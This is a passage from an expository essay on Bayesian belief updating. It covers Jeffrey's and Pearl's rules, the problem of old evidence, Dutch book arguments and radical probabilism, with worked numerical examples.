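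Jeffrey noticed the error and found that dividing by the total would fix it, but he never discussed this in print. Wagner published the remedy after Jeffrey's death. After this rescaling, only the ratios between the factors matter, and these ratios are the Bayes factors. For the person who began with probabilities of .50, .30 and .20, the ratios 56:20:3 give new probabilities of .81, .17 and .02. Jeffrey and Michael Hendrickson had already used a version of the rule with Bayes factors in another paper, *Probabilizing Pathology*, at about the same time.

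Wagner proved that if each observation has the same Bayes factors whether it comes first or second, the final credences are the same. The converse also holds if the two partitions overlap enough: for any two members of one partition, some member of the other must be compatible with both. In the party example all four combinations are possible, so the woman's two final distributions can agree only if the laugh and the coat each have the same Bayes factors in both orders. Equal ratios, then, represent equal learning, and equal final probabilities generally do not. (Weisberg later used this result against Jeffrey's rule, in an argument about background beliefs.)

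Ratios also help when people pool their opinions. Suppose the histopathologist had a credence of 1/3 in each diagnosis before she saw the slide, and credences of 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2 afterwards. The slide's ratios were 2:1:3. A surgeon who had independent reasons to start with 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 can combine these ratios with his own credences and get .50, .125 and .375. If he adopted her new credences instead, he would ignore what he already knew. But he can use the ratios only if he has definite credences to multiply, whereas Jeffrey's original rule works without any.

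The computer scientist Judea Pearl recommended virtual evidence in *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems* (1988). He thought people could more easily judge whether two pieces of evidence were independent given the hypotheses than whether a set of conditional probabilities had stayed rigid. Two doctors who read the same slide do not provide independent likelihood ratios. A surgeon who multiplied his odds by both would count the same evidence twice, like the man who kept staring at the cloth.

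Pearl's book was mainly about Bayesian networks, diagrams in which arrows connect variables and a table for each variable gives its probabilities given the variables that point to it. In a network for the cloth, arrows run from its colour to how it looks and to whether it sells. To update the network, a program passes lists of numbers between neighbouring variables, with probabilities travelling along the arrows and likelihood ratios travelling against them. So the colour variable receives 56:20:3 from the look of the cloth. If the cloth then sells, the colour variable also receives .4:.4:.8, or 1:1:2, from the sale. The program multiplies the original probabilities of .30, .30 and .40 by both lists and rescales, which gives .667, .238 and .095.

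The calculation at the colour variable is the same as an update by virtual evidence. It uses the ratios 56:20:3 without describing their source, which might be a proposition about how something looks, a hundred further variables, or a person's unexplained judgment. A classical Bayesian can add a proposition for the evidence to the network and conditionalize on it, with the same result, but the evidence affects that result only through the ratios.

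### When Jeffrey's and Pearl's rules disagree

The computer scientist Bart Jacobs has compared the two rules in a series of papers, some with co-authors. *The Mathematics of Changing one's Mind* (2018) uses the example of a disease that affects 1% of people and a test that someone is 80% sure came out positive. Suppose the test is positive for 90% of people with the disease and 5% of people without it. A definitely positive result then raises the probability of disease to 15.4%, and a definitely negative one lowers it to 0.1%.

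Jeffrey's rule gives a new probability of disease of (.8 × 15.4%) + (.2 × 0.1%), or about 12%, the figure in the paper. Under Pearl's rule, the evidence favours a positive result over a negative one by 4:1. Someone with the disease has a .9 chance of a positive result and a .1 chance of a negative one, so the evidence has a weight of (.8 × .9) + (.2 × .1) = .74 if the disease is present. If it is absent, the weight is (.8 × .05) + (.2 × .95) = .23. Multiplying these weights by the prior probabilities, 1% and 99%, and rescaling gives a probability of disease of about 3%.

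| How sure the result was positive | Jeffrey | Pearl |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 7.7% | 1.0% |
| 80% | 12.3% | 3.1% |
| 95% | 14.6% | 8.4% |
| 100% | 15.4% | 15.4% |

The two rules agree when the test result is certain. When it is uncertain, Jeffrey's figures lie on a straight line and Pearl's on a curve, because the rules interpret the input differently. Under Pearl's rule, the input in the 50% row means that the evidence favours neither result, so the probability of disease stays at 1%. Under Jeffrey's, it means that a positive result now has a probability of 50%, up from 5.85% before the evidence.

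A nurse who looks at a smudged test strip and says she is "80% sure" it is positive could mean two things. She may mean that a positive test is four times as likely as a negative one to produce a strip this smudged. In that case Pearl's rule is right, and she should give a positive result a probability of only about 20%. Or she may have already allowed for the rarity of positive results and still put the probability at .8. In that case Jeffrey's rule is right, and the evidence must have favoured a positive result by about 64:1. If she puts 64:1 into Pearl's rule, she gets the same 12% probability of disease as Jeffrey's rule gives. Hei Chan and Adnan Darwiche argued in 2005 that the two methods differ in how they specify the evidence and that people can translate between them. Both formulas are correct, but in this example a mistake about what the nurse means changes the probability of disease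 by a factor of four.

Later papers in the series turned from one uncertain result to many pieces of data. *Pearl's and Jeffrey's Update as Modes of Learning in Probabilistic Programming* (2023) associates Pearl's rule with an individual who takes a couple of tests, and Jeffrey's with a population that takes many. If one person takes the test three times, with independent errors, and gets two positive results and one negative, updating on each result in turn gives a probability of disease of about 26%. If instead two thirds of a large group test positive, averaging the updates for a positive and a negative result gives about 10%. The paper does not claim to settle when to use each rule. *Getting Wiser from Multiple Data* (2024) explains the difference in terms of whether the pieces of evidence are assumed to be independent.

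It also reports that Jeffrey's rule is central to Expectation Maximisation, a standard method for estimating hidden quantities from data. Suppose 80% of a population test positive for a disease. One step of Jeffrey's rule moves the estimated share of people who have the disease from 1% to 12%. If we replace the 1% with 12%, keep the test's error rates, and apply the rule to the same data again, we get 58%. With further rounds, the estimate approaches 88%, the share at which 80% of people would test positive.

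Garber objected to repetition, but it is harmless here because the rounds fit an estimate to one set of data and stop at the figure that fits best. This case is also very different from that of the man with the candle, who has a single glance and no population to estimate. For him, the question is still whether his probability of .70 for green includes what he believed before he looked.

### The smallest change

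A different line of work tried to justify Jeffrey's rule as the least disruptive way to accept new probabilities for a partition. The usual measure of disruption is relative entropy,

I(q, p) = Σ q(w) log[q(w)/p(w)]

where p and q are the old and new probabilities and w runs over the finest possibilities. It is zero when nothing changes and positive otherwise. Peter Williams showed in 1980 that if the evidence fixes the new probabilities of a partition and nothing else, Jeffrey's rule gives the q with the lowest relative entropy. To see why, we can split the total into two parts:

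I(q, p) = Σᵢ q(Eᵢ) log[q(Eᵢ)/p(Eᵢ)] + Σᵢ q(Eᵢ) × I(q given Eᵢ, p given Eᵢ)

The new probabilities of the partition determine the first sum. The second sum can't be negative, and it is zero exactly when the probabilities conditional on each Eᵢ stay the same, a condition called rigidity.

The result depends somewhat on the measure. Weisberg also considers variational distance, which is half the sum of the absolute changes in probability. Jeffrey's rule minimizes this distance too, but so do other rules. For example, when the man's credence that the cloth is green rises by .40, he could assign the whole increase to the possibility that it is green and will sell. The variational distance would be the same as under Jeffrey's rule, but his credence that the cloth will sell if it is green would jump from .4 to about .74.

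The argument also assumes that new probabilities for the partition are all the evidence supplies. For the woman with the jelly bean, the smallest change that makes "green" certain leaves her credence in mint at 1/2 instead of 2/3, because it ignores the shade. Minimizing change is sensible only after someone has judged what the observation taught them, so it can't replace the judgment that rigidity holds. List, Bradley and Dietrich reach a similar position without measuring distance. They derive Bayes's rule as one of a family of rules that satisfy the same axioms and differ only in the kind of input they take.

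Van Fraassen used the story of Private Judy Benjamin to warn about relying on relative entropy in cases that Jeffrey's rule does not cover. A message from her base gives odds of 3:1 for east over west if she is in the northern half of the field, and does not seem to bear on whether she is in that half. But minimizing relative entropy lowers her credence in the north from .50 to about .47. Odds of 3:1 for the west would have lowered it by the same amount, and any other uneven odds would also have lowered it to some extent. Before she turns on the radio, she can therefore foresee that the message may lower her credence in the north but can't raise it, which violates the martingale property.

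Weisberg states the measure with p and q exchanged. When the input is new probabilities for a partition, this version also leads to Jeffrey's rule, at least if none of them is zero, but in Judy's case it keeps the north at exactly .50. That result seems less plausible if the base reports odds of a million to one, because Judy can then almost rule out the northwest. If she conditionalized on not being there, three equally likely quarters would remain and her credence in the north would be 1/3. The original measure gives a figure very close to 1/3, while the exchanged one still gives .50. So "the smallest change" has no single meaning when the input is something other than new probabilities for a partition.

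### Betting against a known rule

David Lewis devised a Dutch book argument for conditionalization that uses bets at two times, and Paul Teller published it in 1973. The argument applies to the woman with the urns if she plans to respond to a black ball by raising her credence in urn 1 to 9/10, although her credence in urn 1 given a black ball is 3/7.

A bookmaker who knows her plan makes two deals with her before the draw. He buys a $1 ticket on urn 1 from her for about 43 cents, with the sale cancelled and refunded if the ball is white. He also sells her a ticket for 27.5 cents that pays about 47 cents if the ball is black. If the ball is white, she loses the 27.5 cents. If it is black, he sells her an ordinary $1 ticket on urn 1 for 90 cents. She has then sold a ticket for 43 cents and bought its equivalent for 90, losing 47 cents. Her other ticket pays enough to cover that loss, but not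 the 27.5 cents she paid for it. Each deal seems fair to her when she makes it.

Brad Armendt extended the argument to Jeffrey's rule in 1980. Suppose the man with the cloth gives a sale a probability of .8 if the cloth is violet, and will lower this to .6 when he looks at it by candlelight, whatever happens to his credences in the colours. Before he looks, the bookmaker sells him two tickets. The first costs 80 cents and pays $1 if the cloth is sold, but its price is refunded if the cloth is not violet. The second costs 8 cents and pays 20 cents if the cloth is violet. After he looks, the bookmaker buys from him, for 60 cents, a ticket on the same terms as the first. If the cloth is violet, the man loses 20 cents on the two sale tickets and collects 20 on the colour ticket, so he is down the 8 cents he paid for it. If the cloth is another colour, the prices of both sale tickets are refunded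 and he still loses the 8 cents.

The bookmaker must know in advance that the .8 will fall, because if it were going to rise, he would have to buy the first ticket, not sell it. He does not need to know how the colours will look by candlelight, but someone must eventually establish the colour, or nobody can settle the bets.

In the jelly bean example, the woman's credence in mint, given that the bean is green, is 1/2 before she draws it. She knows that seeing the shade will change this to 2/3 or 1/3, so she knows that her credences will not be rigid relative to "green". But neither she nor a bookmaker with the same information knows which way they will move, so he can't guarantee a profit by buying or selling bets, even if he knows how she responds to each shade.

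In 1987 Skyrms studied the coherence of updating rules for people whose evidence is uncertain, and concluded that Jeffrey's rule, applied to an appropriate partition, has the same status as conditionalization on an appropriate proposition. This is a substantial result for Jeffrey, because a defender of conditionalization can't then use this kind of betting argument to show that evidence must be certain. Like Armendt's argument, though, it concerns a person with a rule for changing her beliefs and a bookmaker who can work out from the rule how she will respond. Rigidity is not enough to protect such a person either. If the man knew that his credence in violet was bound to fall from .40, a bookmaker could sell him a ticket on violet before the glance and buy it back for less afterwards.

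Many people have no such rule to reveal. The histopathologist can't say in advance what she would think of every slide she might see. Even if she expects to keep her survival figures of .4, .6 and .9, a slide may remind her of a case that makes her doubt one of them. A bookmaker who can't predict which figure she will revise, or in which direction, has no way to choose his first bets.

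## Learning a proof or an explanation: old evidence and logical learning, 1967–1995

Almost all the changes of belief described so far began with an observation. But people also change their minds by thinking, for example when they work out a proof or find that a theory explains something they already knew. In papers from 1983 and 1995, Jeffrey tried to explain how a scientist's beliefs should change when she derives a familiar fact from a new theory. Both papers bear directly on logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from what one already knows. The AI researcher Abram Demski nevertheless wrote in his 2020 essay *Radical Probabilism* that Jeffrey's philosophy seemed to have no roots in worries about logical uncertainty.

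### Logical omniscience

The laws of probability give every logical truth a probability of 1. If H implies E, they also give "H and not E" a probability of 0. This holds even for someone who hasn't noticed the implication, so a person who obeys the laws perfectly has to know all of logic. Philosophers call this requirement logical omniscience.

Mathematics raises the same difficulty. The 1,000th decimal digit of pi is 9. Suppose a woman who has never looked it up gives each of the ten digits a credence of 1/10. She will sell for 10 cents a ticket that pays $1 if the digit is 9, and she is bound to lose 90 cents. According to the usual Dutch book argument, her credences are therefore incoherent. Savage acknowledged in 1967 that his theory would require someone betting on a remote digit of pi to compute it, even if the computation cost more than the prize.

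In "Slightly More Realistic Personal Probability", published the same year, Ian Hacking proposed a weaker requirement, that people be certain only of the logical truths they know. A bookmaker who knows no more about pi than the woman does can't tell that he should buy her ticket on 9 rather than the one on 4. Under Hacking's requirement, all ten digits are open possibilities for her until she computes the right one and can rule out the other nine. The drawback is that the theory demands less of people the less logic they know, so someone who has missed a one-step inference breaks none of its rules.

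### Mercury and general relativity

In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier reported that the perihelion of Mercury, the point of its orbit closest to the sun, was advancing slightly faster than Newton's theory allowed. The excess is about 43 arcseconds a century, or roughly a hundredth of a degree. In November 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for this excess, and physicists took the result as strong support for the theory.

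The philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out in 1980 that conditionalization cannot represent this support. Let H be general relativity and E the advance of the perihelion. Astronomers had been certain of E for decades, so P(E) = 1. It follows that P(E|H) = 1 as well, and Bayes's theorem gives

P(H|E) = P(H) × P(E|H) / P(E) = P(H)

This is the problem of old evidence, which Jeffrey called "the really troubling one" of Glymour's criticisms. His own view that evidence need not be certain did little to solve it because, as he proved, conditionalizing on E cannot change the probability of H by more than the probability of not-E. If the astronomers were 99% sure of the advance, conditionalizing on it could add at most .01 to their credence in the theory.

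Some people deny that there is a problem. *The Epistemic Value of Novel Predictive Success in Scientific and Criminal Investigations* (2025) compares old evidence to a positive blood test. A doctor who has seen the result still asks how often healthy people test positive, and she doesn't answer "always" just because this patient did. In the paper's example, 5% of healthy people test positive, and a patient who tests positive has only about a .17 probability of having the disease. Physicists could likewise ask how probable the advance would be if general relativity were false.

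That is a reasonable way to measure the strength of the evidence. But the doctor can use credences from before the test, whereas Einstein knew about the advance before he had thought of the theory. To apply the measure to him, we would have to work out what he would have believed about general relativity if he had never heard of the advance. Bas van Fraassen, in *The Problem of Old Evidence*, called the project of specifying such credences "hopeless and misguided".

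### Garber's solution

In 1983 Garber traced the problem of old evidence to logical omniscience, the assumption that an agent knows every logical truth. The advance of Mercury's perihelion was already known in 1915, but Einstein had only just learned that general relativity implied it. Garber proposed that this discovery, rather than the advance itself, supported the theory.

Suppose a physicist is certain of E and gives H a credence of .20, but hasn't yet calculated whether H implies E. She thinks the chance that it does is .60 if H is true and .10 if H is false.

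| | H implies E | H does not imply E | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| H true | .12 | .08 | .20 |
| H false | .08 | .72 | .80 |
| Total | .20 | .80 | 1.00 |

When she finds that H implies E, she conditionalizes on that, and her credence in H rises to .12/.20 = .60. If she had found that it didn't, her credence would have fallen to .08/.80 = .10.

On the standard view she could not have these credences at all, since "H implies E" is either a logical truth or a logical falsehood and must have a probability of 1 or 0. Garber got around this by adding "H implies E" to her language as a simple sentence, with no internal structure for the laws of probability to act on. One further rule gives the sentence some of its intended meaning:

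P(H and "H implies E") = P(H and E and "H implies E")

Garber showed that a person can be unsure what her theory implies and still obey the ordinary laws of probability, along with the rule that if a theory H is true and implies E, then E is true.

The result depends on the figures of .60 and .10. If she had thought the implication more likely if H were false than if H were true, discovering it would have counted against H. Jeffrey's example is a theory of acupuncture that turns out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an effect of gravity on light. Nobody would expect a true theory of acupuncture to do that, but a self-contradictory theory implies everything, so the discovery would be a sign that the theory contradicts itself.

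### Newton and the tides

In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey adopted Garber's approach but thought it left out the fact that E was already known. Garber's condition for support compares how probable it is that H implies E if H is true and if H is false, and the condition would be the same if nobody had ever observed E. But general relativity gained support because it implied something that astronomers knew to be true. Jeffrey preferred to call the problem of old evidence the problem of new explanation.

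Jeffrey considered Newton's explanation of the tides. He doubted that Newton knew the detailed facts, such as that tides are highest around new and full moon, when he formulated his theory of gravitation. But Newton thought that his theory ought to explain the truth about the tides, whatever it was, and he knew whom to ask for the facts. Jeffrey therefore distinguished discovering that the theory implies something about the tides (S) from discovering that it implies the truth about them (R). The following figures illustrate what Newton's credences might have been.

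| | Theory true | Theory false |
|---|---|---|
| Implies the truth about the tides | .10 | .10 |
| Implies something false about them | 0 | .30 |
| Implies nothing about them | .10 | .40 |

The 0 is there because a true theory can't imply a falsehood. If Newton learns only S, his credence in the theory stays at .10/.50 = .20. If he learns R, it rises to .10/.20 = .50. The facts about the tides account for the difference.

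With help from David Lewis, John Etchemendy and Calvin Normore, Jeffrey proved that R supports a theory H whenever two conditions hold. The person must not already be sure that H implies nothing false on the subject, and learning S must not make H less probable. The proof is short:

P(H and R) = P(H and S) ≥ P(H) × P(S) > P(H) × P(R)

The equality holds because a true theory has only true implications. The second condition gives the first inequality. The first condition gives the last inequality, because it means that S is more probable than R. Dividing by P(R) gives P(H|R) > P(H).

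The theorem also explains why a known fact doesn't confirm a theory built to imply it. Someone might form a theory by joining a known fact about the tides to an unrelated claim. They would be sure from the start that the theory implied the fact, so they would learn nothing by deriving it.

Newton, by contrast, learned R when he derived a fact he already accepted. Jeffrey opened this essay by denying that all learning is conditionalization, but he treated logical learning as conditionalizing on a proposition about what a theory implies.

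### Probability reparation, 1995

In *Probability reparation*, Jeffrey (1995) expanded on a different method, found in his 1992 collection, that needs no proposition about the implication. *The Theory of Fallible Probability and The Dynamics of Degrees of Belief* (2008) describes it as turning a "defective" distribution into a "repaired" one. The physicist's credences in early 1915 are defective because they reflect the advance of the perihelion but not her theory's explanation of it. To repair them, she goes back to the credences she might have had before she knew about either.

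In a simple version, she would have given H a credence of .20, and E a credence of .20 whether or not H was true.

| | Before either | After deriving E from H | After also learning E |
|---|---|---|---|
| H and E | .04 | .20 | .56 |
| H without E | .16 | 0 | 0 |
| E without H | .16 | .16 | .44 |
| Neither | .64 | .64 | 0 |

If she had learned E alone, her credence in H would have been .04/.20 = .20, which is what it was in early 1915. But suppose she had derived E from H first. The derivation rules out "H without E", and its .16 moves to "H and E". This is an application of Jeffrey's rule to the partition "H and E", "H without E" and "not H", whose new probabilities are .20, 0 and .80. E remains as probable given "not H" as before. She then conditionalizes on E, and her credence in H becomes .20/.36, or about .56.

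If she had conditionalized on "not both H and not-E", she would have deleted the .16 instead of moving it, and rescaled the rest. Learning E would then have brought H back to exactly .20. Moving the .16 assumes that finding out what a theory predicts doesn't change the theory's probability until one takes into account whether the prediction is true. This assumption doesn't hold for the acupuncture theory.

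She doesn't have to go through the two steps in this order. The derivation multiplies the probability of "H and E" by 5 and leaves the probability of "E without H" unchanged. In early 1915 her odds on H were 1:4, so she can multiply them by 5 to get 5:4, which is again a probability of .56.

In *Old Evidence and New Explanation III*, Wagner argued that no approach of Garber's type could reproduce this method's results. He had already extended the method to old evidence that is only probable and to theories that make the evidence probable without implying it. For example, if the physicist is 90% sure of the advance and finds that her theory gives it a probability of .95, multiplying in the same way raises her credence in H from .20 to .52. *The Theory of Fallible Probability* rejects both Jeffrey's result and Wagner's extensions, based on its own method for estimating probabilities from fallible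 evidence.

### Is the second method necessary?

Jeffrey's *Subjective Probability* contains a version of the second method. In a 2005 review of the book, the philosopher Branden Fitelson saw no good reason to replace Garber's solution with the method, and found Garber's simpler. People use Jeffrey's rule when evidence is uncertain or when no sentence expresses what they have learned. But the problem of old evidence arises in its original form only if E is certain, and Garber had already supplied a sentence for the implication.

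He was right that a sentence is available, but the physicist may have had no credence in "H implies E" before she did the calculation, especially if it had never occurred to her that her theory might bear on Mercury. Similarly, the man with the candle may have had no earlier credence that the cloth would look exactly as it did. Jeffrey's second method avoids this problem, but it needs the credence in E that she would have had before she knew about the advance, which may be just as hard to supply. Van Fraassen objected to credences of this kind and thought that Garber's solution had the same problem.

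Stephan Hartmann and Fitelson published a version of Garber's solution in 2015 that needs fewer exact figures. They replaced "H implies E" with "H adequately explains E" and added the possibility that H's best competitor explains it. Suppose the physicist's credence in H would be .60 if only H explained the advance, .30 if both theories did, .20 if neither did and .05 if only the competitor did. Then her credence given that H explains the advance must be between .30 and .60, and her credence given that it doesn't must be between .05 and .20. So learning that H explains the advance would raise her credence in H, however likely she thought each of the four cases. The same holds for any numbers where the first two are above the last two, whatever the probability of E.

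None of these methods explains why the advance of the perihelion still counts as evidence for general relativity. A physicist today has known both the advance and its derivation since she was a student, so conditionalizing on either would change nothing. The comparison with the blood test is more useful, because how well a theory accounts for a fact does not depend on when anyone learned it.

### One implication at a time

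*Radical Probabilism* is right about where Jeffrey's view came from. He first developed his updating rule to handle things seen in poor light, not proofs. But by 1983 he had explained how a person could learn something by deriving it, and in 1995 he used his own rule to explain such learning.

The explanation covers only the discovery of a single logical relation. Garber's physicist can be unsure whether her theory implies E, but she must recognize every truth of elementary propositional logic immediately. Some of these truths are very hard to recognize. A computer testing a million rows a second would need about 36 years to check a formula with 50 sentence letters by truth table.

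Jeffrey's and Garber's methods also describe the physicist's credences only before and after the derivation. Halfway through, she may have a rough answer of about the right size, and presumably she should already be somewhat more confident in her theory, but neither method determines how much. (Logical induction, an algorithm from 2016, assigns credences at each stage of a continuing search for proofs.) Jeffrey and Garber also didn't account for the time and effort that thinking takes, so Savage's gambler still can't tell whether the digit of pi is worth computing.

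## Radical probabilism: changing one's mind without a fixed rule, 1983–2007

The man with the candle, the woman with the jelly bean and the physicist with her derivation all had good reason to change their minds, but no single rule describes all three changes, and Jeffrey saw no need for one. His mature view, which he called radical probabilism, holds that belief needs no certain foundation and that rational belief change need not follow a fixed rule. He set it out in several essays, including *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, *Radical probabilism (prospectus for a user's manual)* (1992) and his 1998 presidential address to the Philosophy of Science Association, "I Was a Teenage Logical Positivist (Now a Septuagenarian Radical Probabilist)". In *Richard Jeffrey, Curriculum Vitae*, he traced his view of probability back to his teenage logical positivism.

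### Three Bayes's rules

In the 1983 essay, Jeffrey distinguished three things called Bayes's rule. One is to conditionalize on new evidence, another is to choose acts by expected utility, and the third specifies the correct probability function to start from before any evidence. Jeffrey held that Bayes accepted all three, but he himself kept only the rule about choice.

So there is no privileged starting point, and the evidence need not be certain either. Simon Huttegger's chapter *Radical Probabilism* opens with Jeffrey's remark that "it can be probabilities all the way down, to the roots". Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2005), in *Probability All The Way Up (Or No Probability At All)*, add that probability never becomes certainty unless the data logically exclude every alternative. If someone starts with even odds and makes six independent observations that each favour a hypothesis by 10:1,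 the odds rise to a million to one, but the probability is still below 1.

Jeffrey held that neither conditionalization nor his own updating rule is always right, and he didn't think the theorems about the smallest change in probability altered this. He thought these theorems showed that the measures of closeness were adequate, since the rules needed no further support when their conditions held and had no support when those conditions failed.

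Bradley argues that a change in someone's conditional beliefs can also be basic, that is, not the result of conditionalizing on some fact. For example, if Private Judy Benjamin responds to her message by adopting odds of 3:1 for east over west within the northern half, and leaves everything else alone, her credences become .375 for the northeast, .125 for the northwest and .25 for each southern quarter. Her credence in the north stays at .50.

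A radical probabilist also does not need a definite credence in every proposition. Suppose a woman gives a probability of .3 to a parcel arriving on Tuesday and .8 to a couriers' strike that day, but has no view on how likely it is that both will happen. The laws of probability require only that the probability of both be between .1 and .3. Jeffrey represented such a state of belief by the set of all probability functions that fit the judgments she has made. She conditionalizes on new evidence by conditionalizing every function in the set.

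Jeffrey expected that the new set would usually overlap partly with the old one, and that in some cases it would be smaller. But conditionalizing can also make a credence vaguer, as Teddy Seidenfeld and Larry Wasserman showed in 1993. Suppose the woman is sure a coin is fair but has no view about whether a certain horse won yesterday, so her credence that it won covers the whole range from 0 to 1. A friend who knows both results tells her only whether "the coin landed heads" and "the horse won" have the same truth value. If they do, her credence in heads must equal her credence that the horse won, and if they don't, it must equal her credence that the horse lost. Both of those cover the whole range, so she can foresee that her credence in heads will go from exactly .5 to completely vague, whatever her friend says.

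### Prices today and prices tomorrow

In *Diachronic Coherence and Radical Probabilism*, Skyrms (2006) asked what coherence over time requires of a person if we assume nothing about how she changes her mind. Without a fixed rule, any change of belief may seem allowed. He began with a market and no probabilities.

In his example, an apple costs $1 today and an orange $3. Tomorrow an orange will cost $1, and an apple either $1 or $2. A trader sells one orange today for $3, to be delivered tomorrow, then buys two apples for $2 and keeps the remaining dollar. Tomorrow her apples will fetch at least $2, and the orange she owes will cost $1, so she profits whatever happens. According to a basic theorem of finance, a riskless profit is impossible exactly when today's list of prices is a weighted sum of tomorrow's possible lists, with no negative weights. To rule out such a profit here, an apple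 must cost at least as much as an orange today, and at most twice as much.

Skyrms then let the goods be tickets that pay $1 if some proposition is true, so their prices are the person's credences. If a dollar tomorrow is worth a dollar today, the person's credences today must be a weighted average of the credences they might have tomorrow.

The ordinary laws of probability follow if we also assume that the truth eventually comes out. On the day it does, a ticket on "A or B", where A and B are incompatible, is worth exactly as much as a ticket on A plus a ticket on B. Averaging preserves this equality, so the earlier prices must add up too. The Dutch books of Ramsey and de Finetti are then a special case of an argument about two times, when the bet is made and when it pays. Skyrms noted that this assumption is much stronger than any before it in his argument. An intuitionist, who doesn't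 accept that every proposition is already true or false, may reject this assumption, and then her credences can be coherent without obeying the classical laws.

Tickets on tomorrow's credences avoid this difficulty, because the woman will know tomorrow how strongly she believes there was life on Mars, even if nobody ever finds out whether there was.

### The martingale property and reflection

Suppose that one ticket pays $1 if her credence in A tomorrow is .9, and that another pays $1 if her credence tomorrow is .9 and A is true. If her credence turns out to be something else, both tickets will be worthless. If it is .9, the first ticket will be worth $1 and the second 90 cents. So the second must cost nine tenths as much as the first today. In general,

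P_today(A | P_tomorrow(A) = r) = r

Bas van Fraassen proposed this principle in his 1984 paper "Belief and the Will", and it is known as reflection. The weaker martingale property requires only that today's credence equal today's expectation of tomorrow's:

P_today(A) = Σ r × P_today(P_tomorrow(A) = r)

In 1983, the statistician Michael Goldstein argued in "The Prevision of a Prevision" that a person's current probability for a claim should equal the average of the probabilities they might later give it, weighted by how likely they now think each one is. The reflection principle implies this by the law of total probability. It requires that a person's current probability for a claim, on the condition that their later probability for it will be r, also be r.

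An example Jeffrey took from Diaconis and Zabell helps separate the two. A woman is about to hear a recording of an actor reading Shakespeare. She is sure he is either Laurence Olivier or John Gielgud, and gives each a credence of .5. She expects the voice to leave her 90% confident of one or the other, though she can't say beforehand, and won't be able to say afterwards, which features of it persuaded her. If she thinks the two results equally likely, her expected credence in Gielgud is (.5 × .9) + (.5 × .1) = .5, the same as her current credence, so her credences have the martingale property.

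If her credence in Gielgud today were .6, with the same expectations about tomorrow, a bookmaker could make three deals with her.

| | Credence rises to .9 | Credence falls to .1 |
|---|---|---|
| Today she buys a $1 ticket on Gielgud | –60 cents | –60 cents |
| Today she buys a ticket that pays 80 cents if her credence falls to .1 | –40 cents | –40 + 80 cents |
| Tomorrow she sells back the ticket on Gielgud | +90 cents | +10 cents |
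| Total | –10 cents | –10 cents |

She considers every price fair when she agrees to it. The bookmaker only needs to know what she believes today, including what she believes about tomorrow, and to trade with her again when her credence has changed. He doesn't need to know who the actor is, which way her credence will move, or how she responds to voices. In the Dutch books for Jeffrey's rule, he also had to know how her conditional credences would change.

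Suppose her credence is .5 again, but she thinks she is wrong about voices more often than right. Her probability that the voice is Gielgud's is .4 given that her credence will rise to .9, and .6 given that it will fall to .1. Her expected future credence is still .5, so the martingale property holds, but reflection fails. The bookmaker can exploit this too. He buys a $1 ticket on Gielgud from her for 40 cents, to be cancelled unless her credence rises to .9. He also sells her, for 25 cents, a ticket that pays 50 cents if it does rise. If it rises, he sells the Gielgud ticket back to her for 90 cents. She loses 25 cents either way. The betting argument therefore supports both principles or neither.

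A defender of the classical view might say that a person who satisfies reflection is conditionalizing after all, on the proposition that her credence has become .9. Skyrms accepted this as a formal point, but said that such propositions are quite different from the reports of sense experience that C. I. Lewis had in mind. They also don't help the woman while she listens, because she has to make up her mind about the voice before it is true that her credence is .9.

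### Why beliefs settle down

If a person's credences have the martingale property today and on every later day, whatever happens in the meantime, she must be certain today that they will eventually converge.

Suppose a speculator buys a $1 ticket on A from her whenever her credence is .4 or less, and sells it back whenever her credence reaches .6 or more. Each completed round earns him at least 20 cents. He holds at most one ticket at a time and paid no more than 40 cents for it, so he can lose at most 40 cents on an unfinished round. But by her credences today, every trade is fair and his expected profit is zero, so 20 cents times the expected number of completed rounds can't exceed 40 cents. She therefore expects at most two completed rounds, however many days pass, and gives probability zero to her credence swinging forever between .4 and .6. The same argument works for any other pair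 of numbers, and a credence that stays between 0 and 1 and can't swing forever between any pair must settle on some value.

The last step adds up the probabilities of infinitely many possibilities, each with probability zero. This requires countable additivity, which de Finetti rejected. Skyrms reports that a version of the result holds without countable additivity if people may make only finitely many bets at a time, and he credits this to Zabell's *It All Adds Up*. In *The structure of radical probabilism*, Skyrms had claimed that coherence over time gives Jeffrey's philosophy enough structure to establish both convergence and the value of knowledge.

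Credences can converge without converging on the truth. Someone who keeps a credence of .5 in A for ever, whatever she sees, has credences that converge. So does someone who trusts tea leaves and ends up almost certain of a falsehood. The theorem also concerns what a person must believe about her own future, which may not be what happens. Demski's *Radical Probabilism* gives the example of a woman who thinks that a coin's probability of heads is either 1/3 or 2/3, and gives each hypothesis a credence of .5. She conditionalizes on every toss. If either hypothesis were true, her credence would converge on it, so she is certain of convergence. But the coin is fair. Each head doubles her odds on 2/3 and each tail halves them, so her credence in the 2/3 hypothesis will go above .88 and below .12 infinitely many times.

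Zabell's result doesn't support Demski's claim that radical probabilists can demand convergence while classical Bayesians can't guarantee it. The woman with the coin is a classical Bayesian whose credences have the martingale property, so the theorem applies to her too. It is true but no use to her, because she gave the actual coin a probability of zero. Demski's own proof uses an imaginary bookmaker who keeps trading like the speculator and makes money without limit from anyone whose credences actually swing for ever. The speculator has no guaranteed gain of the usual kind, because on any given day he may be holding a ticket that he can never sell at a profit. The argument therefore requires a notion of coherence that depends on what the credences actually do, and Demski notes that his proof belongs to the setting of logical induction.

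### Whether to look before choosing

I. J. Good proved in 1967 that a person who conditionalizes should never expect to do worse by collecting free evidence before she makes a decision. Savage had a similar result. Their proofs assumed that she learns some proposition for certain, so they leave open whether uncertain evidence, such as a glance by candlelight, is also worth having.

Suppose someone will pay the woman with the recording $10 for naming the actor correctly. If she answers before hearing him, she expects $5. If she listens first, she will be 90% confident of one name and will give it. Provided she trusts the credence she will have, she expects $9.

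The general argument is short. Let p be her credences now and q the credences that she may have later, and let u(a, K) be the utility of act a in state K. By the martingale property, p is the average of the q's, so the expected utility of any act now is the average of its later expected utilities. Therefore

max_a Σ_K p(K)u(a, K) ≤ Σ_q P(q) × max_a Σ_K q(K)u(a, K)

Choosing the best act for each q, as she does on the right, can't be worse on average than choosing one act for all cases, as she does on the left. The calculation doesn't depend on how she gets from p to q.

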